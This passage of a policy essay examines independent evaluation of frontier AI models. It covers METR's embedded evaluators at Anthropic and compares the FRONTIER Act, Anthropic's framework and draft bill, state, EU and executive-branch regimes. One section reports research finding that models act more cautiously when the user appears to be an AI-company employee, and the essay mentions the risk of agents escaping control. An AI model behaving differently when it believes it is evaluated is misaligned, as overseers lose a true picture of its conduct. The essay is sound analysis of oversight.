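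But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents. He thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. The two concerns are hard to satisfy together, because the conversations that help an evaluator understand a company can also lead to friendships. The same difficulty arises with resident examiners at banks, where there is some evidence of capture. Fixed terms for evaluators and a waiting period before they can join the company would help somewhat. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods".

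METR's record partly answers the criticism of its independence. It said publicly in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. Neither statement fits an evaluator that approves whatever it sees. But METR admitted in the spring that its relationships had influenced some of its decisions about what to publish. Such relationships are more likely to affect minor decisions like these than to make an evaluator lie about a catastrophe.

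The objection about staffing is harder to answer. The OCC has had hundreds of examiners for the largest American banks, while METR has six people at Anthropic. Chiodo thinks an audit team should include someone with matching expertise for each role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. Six people could not cover every role at a leading AI company, but they could examine a few important questions well.

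Some technical problems in evaluation would remain even with more staff. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said at a conference in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, so their results are hard to compare. Repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Evaluators may also have to test the software around a model, because a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one.

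Gyges's remaining objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Unlike a bank, which cannot send its examiners home after a bad report, Anthropic could stop inviting METR or refuse more of its requests. The best reply is that Anthropic has now made its promise in public, so withdrawing would be embarrassing, whereas a company could have left METR's spring pilot without anyone noticing. But embarrassment is a weak deterrent if the alternative is to reveal something worse. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

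Critics also object to the redactions. Chiodo thinks a company has "already lost the game in terms of safety" if its first proposal reserves the right to withhold material. Edwards expects political and commercial considerations to decide what companies remove, whatever technical reasons they give. Amodei's ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable addresses part of this concern, but Anthropic itself applies the rule.

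The companies still have some reason to be careful. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached, but every organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another place someone could steal them from. Redacting a public report does not reduce that risk. A neutral arbiter with access to the full text could protect real secrets while stopping a company from hiding embarrassing facts.

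### Models that adapt to the evaluator

Even an evaluator with full access and no personal ties to the company may get misleading answers from the model. In August, Transluce reported on an experiment that gave leading models the same tasks while changing the user's apparent identity. When the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

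The effects were small on average, so they do not show that models become dangerous to everyone except evaluators. But they complicate embedded evaluation, because an evaluator who uses a company's equipment and internal tools may look to the model like an employee. Better access could therefore give evaluators a less accurate picture of how a model treats ordinary users.

Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models, and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem. An evaluator therefore cannot conclude that the user's identity made no difference just because a newer model's reasoning does not mention the user.

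METR's November assessment was less exposed to this problem because it relied on records and interviews instead of conversations with unreleased models. But it also used benchmark scores, and a model can recognise a benchmark. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is looking. Steinhardt is not convinced that reviewing random conversations would be enough, because it does not help people anticipate problems.

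Evaluators could combine the two approaches by using past conversations to see how a model normally behaves, then giving it new tasks under several identities, as Transluce did, and measuring how much its answers change. An inspector at the benefits agency might submit the same claim once from an official account and once as an ordinary applicant. If the results differed, the inspector would know not to trust tests from the official account.

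## Laws and bills that would require independent evaluation

METR can examine Anthropic only because Anthropic allows it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, objects that giving evaluators access is not oversight if the lab picks them and can remove them. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, calls voluntary access "no system of governance" and says that invited evaluators got only six days to investigate one incident.

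A law could take this choice away from the developer. The main laws and proposals would do so to very different degrees.

| | Who decides that an evaluator is qualified | Who selects and pays the evaluator | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill in Congress) | The US Commerce Department, for the largest developers | The developer | The Commerce Secretary |
| **Anthropic's framework** (June 2026) | Government and industry set standards | An assignment system selects, and financial ties are banned | The government |
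| **Anthropic's draft bill** (October 2026) | The evaluator certifies itself | The developer | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| **California and New York laws** | Nobody | The developer, if it wants an evaluator | Nobody before release |
| **EU code of practice** | The developer, using the code's criteria | The developer | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| **US executive order** (June 2026) | The government does the review | The government | Nobody, under the order itself |

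### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield has long favoured *regulatory markets*, in which governments make AI developers buy oversight from private regulators. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues for them on the grounds that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that self-regulation does not hold companies to what the public wants. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses these markets alongside registration schemes for advanced models and AI agents.

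AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the usual form of these proposals. The government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), which compete to certify that developers have reached it. The government then has to supervise a few IVOs instead of every model.

Developers still choose their overseer in this scheme, so Hadfield's own objection seems to apply. Licensing partly addresses it, because developers can switch IVOs but can't do without one, and the government can close an IVO that is too lenient. However, if licensed IVOs differ in strictness, every developer can choose the most lenient. Licensing therefore has to ensure that even the worst IVO is good enough.

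AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they judge a model safe. This gives insurers a strong reason to be careful about moderate losses. It works less well for a catastrophe, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion.

### The FRONTIER Act

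The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would write IVOs into federal law. According to Roll Call (2026), it grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that a bipartisan group released in June. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

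The strictest rules apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must retain an IVO, which needs a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, the IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. It can lose the licence if its methods become obsolete. It can also lose it if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make.

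The developer must give the IVO timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The assessment covers models that only the developer's own staff use. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The public version can omit trade secrets and other sensitive material. The Under Secretary can read the full text and rule on whether a redaction is too broad, whereas no one has that role in METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

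A larger group of developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. These auditors need no licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The bill does not explicitly apply these two bans to IVOs and leaves rules on their conflicts of interest to later regulations. It also does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one. It does not require random assignment or central pay, which were used in the Gujarat trial to address that problem.

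The standard that IVOs must apply is also loose. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $60 billion but could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. On a simple reading, safeguards pass if they keep the chance of catastrophe below 6 percent. Few people would board an aircraft with nearly a 6 percent chance of crashing, and many of the people the model puts at risk might never use it.

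An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but it cannot block the model itself. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days unless renewed with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

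### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published in June, would require developers to have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of their tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and ensure they had enough funding and access to models. The full framework would also ban financial ties between evaluators and developers, and use an assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for a lenient evaluator. Of all these designs, it is the closest to Gujarat's.

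The framework would let the government block or deter the release of a dangerous model, with fines linked to the company's global revenue. In an essay with the same title, Amodei compares this to aviation, where a regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. He would accept either a government agency or government-authorised private organisations as the evaluator.

Anthropic had been circulating a much weaker draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act. But they could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them, according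 to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects these evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable, imminent and catastrophic. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

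Hashim does credit the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, such as company security and the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that Cimino addressed details without acknowledging the central problem.

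A bipartisan bill with licensed evaluators was already before Congress, so a company could not easily defend asking for less than its ideal law by saying it thought Congress would pass nothing stronger, though that can be a reasonable defence in other cases. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that even OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, supported compulsory outside review.

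### State and European law

Existing American laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a developer to hire an outside evaluator or guarantees an evaluator any access.

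Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic AI risks, which could override an audit requirement in Illinois. States could still regulate other matters, such as child protection. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping override of state laws.

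The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than California does. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access to test their most advanced models. But the developer chooses the evaluators, and can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

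Although the code is voluntary, the AI Act's duties for these models are binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine a provider, require it to restrict or withdraw a model, and evaluate the model itself or through experts it appoints. These evaluations offer a stronger guarantee of independence than anything in the code, because the provider does not choose the Commission's experts.

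### The government as evaluator

The US government has also begun to review new frontier models itself, through a voluntary process set up by President Trump's June 2026 executive order. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

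The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

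This overseer doesn't depend on the developer for money, and it can evidently stop a model within days. But a developer cannot easily show that it has met a standard it has never seen, and the public cannot tell whether the government treats companies alike. The arrangement does poorly on "how", one of Lazar's three standards, even if every decision so far was correct.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the most powerful models to go through an Energy Department testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September, the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

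### Objections to compulsory evaluation

Very few people are qualified to do this work, and most of them work for AI companies. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification, which would attract engineers and auditors. The Foundation for American Innovation also favours licensing specialists over writing detailed technical standards into law. Demand would probably bring in more people, but slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO. If the first report took another six months, it could arrive two years after the bill became law. If the Under Secretary licensed nobody, the duty to retain an IVO would never start.

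Mandatory evaluation might also slow the release of useful models. This objection is stronger against the Hawley–Blumenthal bill than against the FRONTIER Act, which lets a developer release a model without waiting for its IVO's next report. A dangerous model could therefore be in use for months before a regular report covers it, though an IVO must send a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that an earlier approval is no longer valid.

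The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules. The attacks on METR show that sharing secrets with outsiders is risky. The FRONTIER Act therefore lets developers restrict compliance auditors' note-taking and require them to work on site. Security rules for IVOs must be narrowly tailored, and the report must describe any material limit on access. These are sensible compromises, although an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to prove later what a document contained.

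The spending thresholds would exempt smaller firms from the most expensive duties. The more serious problem may be that they exempt too many developers. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model for a tenth of the cost, only Congress could bring that company under the rules.

The fear that officials will misuse a blocking power is well founded, given how little the government has explained about its actions since June. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism, and Anthropic's draft bill includes one by requiring the government to go to court first. But an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control could do a lot of damage before a judge ruled. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and a court reviews it afterwards, which seems better for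 an emergency. A wrongful order could still cost a company weeks of sales. Although the Act would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, an administration might try to justify export controls on other grounds.

The hardest objection to answer is that official approval could make people trust a model more than the evidence warrants. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A licence can establish that an evaluator is independent and competent, but the evaluator would still lack a settled method to use. Cotra would prefer that developers publish their evidence so that researchers can work out what a good standard would be.

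The FRONTIER Act requires IVOs to describe the limits of their assessments, but it protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few organisations might accept the job without some protection, but this much protection means that a careless IVO mainly risks losing its licence. That could happen if it seriously departed from its own plan, even if no harm had occurred.

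The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". The FRONTIER Act covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A licensed IVO could therefore report no problems with a model that wrongly refused benefits to 10,000 people.
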